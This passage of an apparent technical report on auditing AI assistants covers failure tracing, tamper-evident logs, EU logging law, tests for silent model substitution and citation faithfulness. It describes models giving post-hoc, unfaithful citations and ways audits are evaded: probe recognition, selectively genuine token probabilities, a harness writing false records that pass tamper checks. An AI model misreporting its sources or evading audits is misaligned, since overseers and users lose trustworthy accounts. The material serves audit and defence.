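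Zhu and Pu then told the models to rule out other possible origins of the error before answering. The rate fell to 0% for Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at 100% for the other two models. But the instruction also led GPT-5.6 Sol to decline 34% of the questions that did have an answer, up from 24%.

An auditor who uses a model to read traces can run a similar check beforehand by taking a few traces with a known fault and deleting the field that shows where the fault began. If the model still confidently identifies one step as the origin, the auditor can treat its answers on real cases only as leads to follow up.

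### How far the results apply to real systems

The strongest result, that models found no origins without decision content, partly reflects how Zhu and Pu built the test. They designed each pair of traces to be identical once the decision content was removed, so no reader could have scored above 50% except by luck. The models scored zero because 98% of their answers named the step that looked up the label, which was never the origin.

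The experiment shows that removing one small field from a trace can remove all evidence of where the error began, but not that this field is the only evidence in every failure. In a real system, a later tool call might repeat the wrong choice, or a model might mention it in a message. Zhu and Pu got a similar result with a second kind of fault, in which a component accepts evidence that conflicts with other evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% to zero, but this test had only 25 faulty runs, and removing the decision content again made the traces identical.

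Detection was also easier than it would be at the insurer, because every planted fault ended with a check that compared the result with the task. The ferry answer had no such check and raised no error, so the insurer learned of the mistake only because somebody knew the policy. Near-perfect detection in this test doesn't mean that a sparse trace would reveal wrong answers in general.

The name "OpenTelemetry-compatible" could also mislead. The view contains only the fields that Zhu and Pu could map directly from their own format, and they used the same set for OpenInference, so the test can't show which standard is better. The view also leaves out content that operators can record under either standard, so an insurer that had switched on message recording might well have kept the decisive choice. The result is a reason to be wary of traces without content, which OpenTelemetry produces by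 default, but not of every OpenTelemetry deployment.

The same five models did poorly on natural failures. On 218 of TraceElephant's runs, with the full view, they found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases and named the right component in 16.1% to 41.7%. With the content blanked out, they got none right. The full view was not quite complete, because Zhu and Pu shortened each model request to 3,000 characters by removing the middle. TraceElephant's rule about responsibility may also have lowered the models' scores if they named the step that introduced the error. Even allowing for both, recording the content appears necessary for finding where most errors began, but far from sufficient.

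### Which fields to ask for first

Taken together, the experiments support the following order of priority for an operator that can't keep everything, or an auditor who has to choose what to request:

1. What each step decided, such as the rewritten query, the chosen documents, the tool arguments and the draft. With content blanked out, models found almost no origins in planted failures and no decisive steps in natural ones.
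2. The assembled input of each model call. Removing the inputs cost 10 to 11 percentage points on TraceElephant, more than removing the metadata.
3. What each name or label referred to at the time, such as the version of the travel policy. Without this, accuracy on the planted faults fell by 19 to 80 points.
4. Which component acted at each step. This made a large difference in the smaller traces, and it costs almost nothing to store.
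5. The prompts, tools and design of the system. Removing this metadata cost 7 points on TraceElephant.
6. Links from each step to the earlier content it used. Deng and colleagues gained about 12 points from such links, but some models did well on the planted faults without them.
7. Results of later actions, checks and the final status. These help to detect a failure but are poor evidence of where it began.

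The top two rankings are the most secure because evidence from natural failures supports them. The order of the others could change with the type of fault. All the planted faults in the main test began with a wrong choice, so tool results had little chance to matter. At the insurer, the error could instead begin with a database returning an incomplete policy record, and the auditor would then need the raw tool result despite its low rank.

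Some failures will remain unexplained even with good records. In a set of 100 traces described in *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), 15 have no causal explanation attached because the labelling procedure could not find causal evidence in the trace alone. An auditor should therefore report "origin not identifiable" whenever the records fit more than one origin.

Engineers who investigate failures in large computer systems have reached the same view. *Diviner* (2026) argues that people keep looking when a diagnosis is unresolved, but a plausible, unsupported one can send them in the wrong direction. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for data-centre networks that can decline to give a cause. About 60% of its refusals came from missing data and 39% from conflicting evidence. According to the operator's internal reviews, these refusals cut wrongly triggered repairs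 by more than 80%.

An auditor who can't identify the origin of an error can still narrow it down. Suppose the ferry trace lists every passage the search found, and none comes from the amendment. The log doesn't include the rewritten query, and the insurer has since rebuilt its index. The rewriting model may have dropped the word "ferry", or the index may never have contained the amendment, and either would have left the same record. The auditor can report that the error began before the drafting model received its input, but not at which step. As with Zhao's "undecidable" verdict, the auditor should name the missing records, here the rewritten query and the old index.

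## Protecting the records and meeting legal duties to keep them

If records are missing, an auditor may not be able to tell which step made the ferry answer wrong. Records can also change after the event. The insurer's staff run the servers that hold the trace, and some of them might prefer it to show that the drafting model received the amendment but didn't use it, because that would shift the blame to the model's provider. Cryptographic methods can reveal such a change, though they can't prevent it.

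### Hash chains

A content hash stored next to its record gives little protection, because a person who can edit the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by using each hash to calculate the next one. Let $r_i$ be the $i$th record and $H$ a hash function such as SHA-256. Then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i),$$

with a fixed starting value $h_0$. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

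Here is a chain of three records with invented four-character hashes. Someone later changes record 2 to read "Drafting model received clause 14 and the amendment".

| Record | Original text | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee asked about a cancelled ferry | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | Drafting model received clause 14 | b71c | 5d40 |
| 3 | Editing model shortened the draft | 08e2 | c913 |

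An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 5d40 for record 2, but the log contains b71c, so the change is obvious. If the person had also replaced b71c with 5d40, the check would fail at record 3 instead, because the software had used b71c to calculate 08e2. If the person then replaced 08e2 as well, every hash in the log would match its record, and recalculating the chain would not reveal the change.

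If the insurer had sent the original final hash, 08e2, to an outside auditor that day, the auditor could detect the change because the altered log ends in c913. Someone outside the insurer therefore has to hold the latest hash. This could be an auditor, a regulator or a timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time it arrived. The insurer can send the hash without disclosing any customer's data.

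If the insurer sends a hash only once a night, its staff could still rewrite that day's records before then. The outside copy also protects the end of the log. Deleting record 3 would leave a valid chain of two records, and only an auditor who expected the hash 08e2 would notice.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward when the auditor needs only one record. To connect the ferry record to a hash that the auditor received a week later, the insurer would have to hand over every record written in between, including those of other customers.

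A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software first calculates $a_i = H(r_i)$ for each one, and then

$$a_{12} = H(a_1, a_2), \qquad a_{34} = H(a_3, a_4), \qquad R = H(a_{12}, a_{34}).$$

The insurer sends $R$, called the root, to the auditor. To prove later that $r_3$ was in the log, the insurer supplies $r_3$, $a_4$ and $a_{12}$. The auditor hashes $r_3$, combines the result with $a_4$ to get $a_{34}$, and combines that with $a_{12}$. If the result equals $R$, the record was in the log when the insurer sent the root, and nobody has changed it since.

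For a log of $n$ records, the proof needs about $\log_2 n$ extra hashes. A log of a million records needs 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees for these proofs and for short proofs that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one.

### False and missing records in an intact log

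Both methods protect a record only once the software has added it to the log. If the insurer's code wrongly recorded that the model had received the amendment, the chain would preserve that false record. This is why the harness that Dai and colleagues altered could write false records and still pass its tamper check.

An unrecorded event leaves no gap in the chain, because the next record links to the last one written. Similarly, a Merkle proof can show that one ferry record is in the log, but not that the insurer has handed over every record about that request. To find missing events, the auditor has to compare the log with one that another party wrote.

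### Two designs for audit logs

AuditWeave, the software library by Nakrani, uses a SHA-256 hash chain. It has six types of event:

- a source document
- a retrieval
- a data transformation
- a model's output
- a decision
- a person's sign-off

Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and get the evidence behind it in order, along with the result of the integrity check.

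In a test with 10,000 events, AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record each one, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding a plain entry to a list. That is 93 times as long, but still far less than a model call takes. At this rate, recording the six operations in the ferry trace would add about 0.13 milliseconds to a request that took 4,200 milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

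Nakrani also ran 2,000 trials in which a program edited, moved, deleted or inserted an event, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the design of a hash chain, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. None simulated a person who recalculates all the later hashes, as in the three-record example. AuditWeave can't detect that on its own. Nakrani leaves outside copies of the latest hash and Merkle roots to future work, so an insurer using the library would have to arrange them itself.

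*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log that covers a model's whole history within an organisation. Small pieces of code in the training, deployment and monitoring software send events to the log, which auditors can search, verify and export. The log also includes human decisions, such as who approved a deployment or waived a control, and why. At the insurer, it could show who had approved a higher router threshold the week before the ferry answer, whereas a trace of the request would contain at most the threshold itself.

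For systems involving several companies, they suggest signed pointers. A model provider that didn't want to share its log could publish a signed reference to one entry, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. The insurer's auditor could then verify the link to the provider's record without seeing the confidential parts.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design is practical. They describe its overhead as modest but report no timings or tamper tests. They write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the auditor has the latest hash from another source, and their verification function takes only the log file as input. They note that the log shows the order of events, not their causes, and that systems with several components will need common formats and a way to match events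 across logs.

### Full capture and privacy

The evidence on failure attribution favours recording content, but the insurer's content includes customers' names, policy numbers and, in many travel claims, details of an illness. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising personal content and preferring metadata to raw text. When monitoring a live service, their library stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, so an auditor could not use such a log to read what the drafting model received.

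The table compares four ways to limit the exposure.

| Method | What an auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Follow the route and read the remaining text | Any explanation that depends on the removed details |
| Encryption with separate keys | Read everything, if the key holder agrees | Everything, if someone loses or destroys the key |
| Hashes in place of content | Confirm a text that somebody else has kept | The text itself, if nobody has kept it |
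| Short retention | Read everything until the deletion date | Everything after that date |

Redaction works best when the software replaces each detail with a consistent code, so that the same customer is "customer 1" in the question, the policy record and the draft. But if it also removed dates, the auditor could not tell whether the customer had renewed after the amendment took effect. A rerun with redacted text would also not repeat the original request. The software should redact a record before adding it to the hash chain, because deleting details later would break the chain. Alternatively, the insurer can store the texts elsewhere and keep only their hashes in the chain, so that deleting a text does not break the chain.

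Encryption preserves the most evidence. The insurer could encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and give the keys to a department that doesn't run the assistant. Engineers could still see times, model names and errors. If the insurer has to erase a customer's data, it can destroy that customer's key, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. The hash chain stays valid if the hashes cover the encrypted text. But whoever controls the keys can also make evidence unreadable, so the insurer should log every use and deletion of a key.

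Storing only a hash works for documents that the insurer archives anyway, such as old versions of its policies. It is a poor choice for the assembled input, which is created for one request and may not exist anywhere else. Hashes also don't fully hide short, predictable values such as dates of birth. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates, so a program can hash them all and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this.

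Short retention is the simplest method, but it leaves no records for investigating late complaints. A customer might ask about cover in January and discover in September that the answer was wrong. The insurer can stop deletion once a complaint arrives, but the relevant trace may already be gone. For an assistant whose answers affect claims, the best compromise is probably to encrypt the inputs and decisions and store hashes of the archived documents.

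### Copies held by the model provider

The insurer should not rely on its model provider to keep a copy, because retention periods vary between providers, products and contracts. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store the customer's prompts and outputs after returning the answer, sometimes with exceptions. The insurer can still log what it sends and receives, but its log may be the only copy.

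Zero retention can also remove evidence that the insurer never had. If the provider's own router or safety classifier affected the answer, the details may survive only if the provider returned them with the response. An auditor should ask for the contract that applied on the date of the answer and check three things in it:

- whether it covers files, hosted tools and saved conversations as well as model calls
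- whether the provider keeps requests that its safety systems flag
- whether it keeps metadata, such as the served model, after deleting the text

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires logging only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The ferry assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because it answers questions about travel cover and does not assess applicants or set prices.

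Three provisions set out the duties:

- *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring once the system is in use, and let the organisations using it monitor its operation.
- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep these logs. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.
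- *Article 26(6)* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to keep them too.

Both retention duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. The organisation must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. An insurer that built a high-risk system for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

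None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The new regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. It also confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act, so the duty to keep logs does not permit the insurer to keep everything.

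If a high-risk system is already in use on the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. An insurer that launched a high-risk system in November 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design since might never have to comply. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For products in Annex I, the European Commission can limit the logging duties where other EU product law gives at least the same protection.

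### ISO/IEC 24970 and its European companion

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final draft stage by 5 June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, gives it a 2026 publication year in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but still lists the European version as a final draft.

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated an earlier draft for comment as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its main principle is that risk determines what to log. Events that may trigger logging include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests and their outcomes, model drift and human intervention. The organisation has to document and justify its criteria for choosing events, explain any limits it places on logging to protect privacy, and specify what happens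 if the log runs out of space. It has to make events traceable to one another only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

A second draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, adds requirements tied directly to Article 12. It has been open for comment since 28 May 2026. Smith says the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a European standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN plans to publish both European documents by mid-2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

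### Whether router decisions and assembled inputs have to be logged

Article 12 gives a detailed list of what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention router decisions or assembled inputs.

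The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists communication between a system and its components, and the use of stored or external data, as things a log can include. A router's choice would fall under the first and a retrieved passage under the second, but the list doesn't make recording either compulsory. The standard has a separate clause on required information, so an operator should check the published version of that clause before deciding what to leave out.

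The second CEN draft defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as requiring logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without explaining the ferry answer. It might show that the approved version handled an ordinary question about cover, which is true whether or not the search lost the amendment.

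An operator may still have to log a routing decision because of the risk involved. If a high-risk system could fall back to a model that nobody had tested for the task, the switch would be relevant to identifying a risk, and omitting it from the log would be hard to defend. Where harm would be irreversible, the same CEN draft requires the operator to keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

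Much of the routing information belongs to outside suppliers, but the law gives an operator some leverage to obtain it. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The provider of a high-risk system could use the agreement to obtain the served model's exact version and the reason for any fallback. The ferry assistant is probably outside the high-risk category, so the insurer would have to negotiate for the same records without this legal support.

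## Testing whether the provider ran the model it names

The provider's software writes the model name in each response, so even an intact log shows only which model the provider claimed to run. The insurer's log may list a large model for the ferry answer even if the provider ran a different one.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. A provider might switch models to save money or because a server is overloaded. The right model can also behave differently because its configuration changed, as Claude Code users found in 2026. Unlike a fallback that the response reports, these changes may not appear in the log.

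Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or compression got a reliable answer. A hidden instruction that began "You are LLaMA" made models other than LLaMA misidentify themselves.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can instead compare the service with a reference copy, meaning a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. For an open model, the auditor can download the weights (the numbers that define the model) and run it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test:

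1. Choose a set of prompts and the same sampling settings for both sides.
2. Send each prompt several times to the reference copy and to the service.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and measure again, many times over.
5. If the real gap is larger than at least 95% of the random ones, conclude that the two distributions differ.

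The measure of similarity, $k$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two reference answers to a prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the service. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

averaged over the prompts. It is zero if both sides draw from the same distribution. It can also be zero if they differ only in how tokens combine, because $k$ looks at one position at a time.

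In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, this test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But its answers looked like less varied versions of the reference answers, so a changed setting could explain the gap just as well as a substituted model could.

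The test is much weaker when a provider uses a substitute model for only some answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from the original model with answers from a compressed copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate and so no better than chance.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also run the same model in different ways. They may use a different temperature (the setting for randomness), discourage repeated words or add their own instructions. These choices can change the output, so an auditor who treats every difference as fraud will accuse honest providers. Ignoring all differences, however, may let a substituted model go undetected.

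Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this problem. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is how surprising the $t$th token is to the model, $H_t$ is the surprise the model would expect on average and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer, whereas answers from another model tend to remain unusual. The auditor counts the answers with scores above 3 and compares the count with what the claimed model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

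The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest. They also mixed answers from the claimed model with answers from real substitutes. The table shows how often the test detected substitutes for one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary user settings.

| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
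| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute on different hosts, so how a provider runs a substitute can matter as much as which one it chooses. Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the 2024 test and another older test on short answers. With the same allowance for honest differences, neither detected 10% substitution in 200 requests.

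The new test's allowance cannot cover every difference that has a cause other than a change of model. The test flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The endpoint's provider had documented adding its own system prompt, which could explain the result even if the model was unchanged.

### Closed models and resold access

The insurer can't download the weights of a closed model, but if it buys access through a reseller, it can use the official service as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare the reseller's answers with the official service's on simple questions, such as a request for a random letter, number or colour. How often each answer appears differs between models, so these frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The auditor asks the reseller each of five questions 50 times and compares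 the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, with one model claimed and another answering every request. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the stored answers. They used only simulations to study cases where the substitute answers some of the requests. They also acknowledge that a failed test can't distinguish a substitute model from hidden instructions, an added search step or changed settings.

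This method can't check the official service itself, because the reference comes from that service. The insurer could compare the service's current answers with those from an earlier month, but that would show only whether something had changed, not which model ran in either month.

There is reason to suspect that some resellers substitute other models for the ones they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services 187 research papers had used. They tested eight models at three of these resellers between September and December 2025. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check and three more matched the named model, but unusually poorly. On six endpoints whose true models the researchers knew, the fingerprint check wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The 2024 test missed about 19%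 of substitutions.

These results are good evidence that something was wrong at many endpoints, but weaker evidence of what was running. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its score on a hard mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse, so the fingerprint check may have misidentified the substitute. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with little or no reasoning.

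### How many probes to send

Suppose a provider reroutes 2% of requests at random, and each probe (a test request) detects rerouting perfectly. The chance that $n$ probes all miss it is $0.98^n$. For a 95% chance of catching at least one rerouted request, the auditor needs $0.98^n \le 0.05$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

or 149 probes.

Real probes can miss a substitution because the substitute often gives the same answer as the real model. If a probe detects a rerouted request with probability $d$, the auditor has to replace 0.98 with $1 - 0.02d$. The number of probes needed rises to 299 when $d = 0.5$ and to 1,497 when $d = 0.1$. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an auditing method that measures how informative each query is before setting the number to send.

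False alarms further increase the number of probes needed. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 149 probes of an honest service have a 78% chance of producing at least one alarm, so the auditor has to look for more alarms than an honest service would be expected to produce, instead of a single one. In the Qwen test with ordinary settings, Mei and colleagues needed at least six unusual answers out of 200 to flag a service. At a rerouting rate of 2%, only about four of the 200 would come from the substitute.

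The calculation also assumes that rerouting doesn't depend on the request. Suppose the provider reroutes every request that includes a long policy document, and such requests make up 2% of the insurer's traffic. If the auditor sends 149 questions about colours, none will be rerouted, and sending more won't help. If the auditor instead draws 149 requests at random from the insurer's real traffic, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be rerouted. A provider can route by content without bad intent, as openly disclosed safety fallbacks do.

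A dishonest provider could also recognise the probes. Cai and colleagues describe one that checks incoming prompts against known benchmarks and sends only the matches to the real model. Probes that resemble ordinary work are harder to recognise. Methods that estimate the share of rerouted requests are also unreliable if the provider can recognise their probes. *KBF* (2026), for example, fingerprints models with questions at the edge of their knowledge, and its estimate assumes that the rerouting rate is constant and the substitute comes from a known list.

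### Token probabilities and recomputed tokens

Some services return the probability that the model gave each token. An auditor who has the named model's weights can run the same text through a reference copy and compare the probabilities. Compressing a model changes these probabilities much more than it changes the text. Differences in hardware and software also change them slightly, so the auditor has to allow for small mismatches. A provider can defeat the method by withholding the probabilities, or by returning the real ones only when it suspects an audit. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Anthropic returned no probabilities.

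Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the sampling as well. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. A number called the seed determines the noise. An auditor who knows the seed can recalculate each choice and measure how far the provider's token falls short of the expected winner. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model compressed to 4 bits from honest runs almost perfectly, while subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000.

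The auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling procedure. Without the seed, the auditor can still calculate how surprising the tokens are on average, but a provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average looks right. At temperature zero, sampling isn't random, so the auditor doesn't need a seed, but a provider could run the real model only for temperature-zero requests.

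Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero version on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One was close to the uncompressed reference, and another was close to the compressed version it had advertised. Two of the other three used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of their difference.

### Hardware attestation

A provider could instead supply evidence from the hardware that runs the model. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The customer compares the hash in this signed statement, called an attestation, with the expected hash.

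Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 16% longer to arrive, but the machine's total output fell by only 3%. Proving each calculation mathematically would remove the need to trust the chip's maker, but it is far slower. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite would need weeks to prove a 2,000-token answer.

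The customer still has to know the right hash. For a closed model, a published hash could show that the same file ran every time, but not what the file contained. The attestation also has to be tied to each answer, because a router in front of the protected machine could send some requests elsewhere.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | Many answers from the service and a trusted reference | Rare or content-based rerouting, recognised probes |
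| Scoring answers with the claimed model | The model's weights and a few hundred answers | A close substitute, rare rerouting |
| Comparing token probabilities | Weights, and probabilities from the service | Withheld or selectively genuine probabilities |
| Recomputing tokens | Weights, seeds and the sampling procedure | Closed weights, a withheld seed |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips, known hashes and the provider's cooperation | A router outside the protected machine, a stolen signing key |

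### From the service to one past answer

Most of these tests are about a service over a period. They can give good evidence that it sometimes differs from its reference, but they are poor evidence about which model wrote the ferry answer. Suppose an audit establishes that the provider rerouted 2% of requests that month. Suppose also that a check flags half of the substitute's answers and 1% of the real model's. If it flags the ferry answer, the probability that the substitute wrote it is

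$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51.$$

So even after a positive result, the auditor's guess would be little better than chance. The figure also assumes that the provider rerouted ferry questions as often as other questions. The result applies only to the audit period, a limit that Zhang and colleagues note for services that pass.

Stronger evidence about a single answer has to be recorded when the answer is produced. If the model is open and the insurer saved the seed and the assembled input, an auditor can recompute the answer's tokens. A short answer may still have too few tokens to reveal subtle compression of the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that checks on 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verify a batch of answers as a whole, not each answer individually.

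One proposal is for the provider to send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. Two tokens are then enough to detect that the model was compressed to 4 bits. But a provider could let another model write the text, then run the claimed model over it to produce a valid record. This would cancel most of the savings from cheating, but the record still can't prove which model wrote the answer. An attestation tied to the answer could prove this if the hardware is sound and the attested software includes the sampling step.

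Without such records, the insurer's auditor should report the test results and the provider's statement separately. The auditor might write that the provider named the large model for the ferry answer, and that an audit that month detected no substitute. The auditor might add that the audit had a 93% chance of detecting a particular substitute if that substitute had handled 10% of requests.

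## Testing whether cited sources and stated reasons produced the answer

An auditor who knows which model wrote the ferry answer still has to find out why the model denied cover. The answer may come with an explanation, because many assistants cite a passage for each statement and many models write out their reasoning before they reply. Suppose the reply cites clause 14, the old exclusion. The model may have denied cover because of clause 14, or it may have reached that conclusion from its training data and added the citation afterwards. The auditor has to run the model again to find out which happened.

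### Correct and faithful citations

Wang and colleagues' distinction between support and dependence also applies to citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage influenced the statement. If a model names Berlin as Germany's capital from its training data and then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers first and finds a source later. It counts a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. An auditor should test for support and influence separately, because audits often look for a clause that misled the model, and such a clause may have influenced the answer without supporting it.

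### Planting a phrase in another passage

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. They asked it real users' questions and supplied five Wikipedia passages with each. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't answer the question, so a model that cites passages for their content shouldn't cite the altered one.

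The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the search had returned it but the model hadn't originally cited it, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage after the researchers had planted matching words there. The paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations that are unfaithful, but it doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

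The experiment covered one model and one set of questions. The original phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The researchers also had to assume that adding the phrase didn't change how the model reached its answer.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control, subtracting the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted phrase. The main model tested was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

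When they planted the phrase in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model and scoring both differed, so they aren't evidence that models have improved.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited the altered passage somewhere, but every answer had cited it before planting, so this figure overstates the effect. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

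They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, probably because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites that one. The test may therefore overstate post-rationalisation. It could also miss unfaithful citations that don't depend on matching words.

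In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied newer models but measured a different failure. They asked the models about 225 facts that had changed after training, and called a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the answer, which this report would call an incorrect citation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, gave such a citation in 2.6% of graded answers. When all the models received the same saved search results, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. These figures can't be compared with the results of the planting tests, because a citation could be correct and still have had no influence on the answer.

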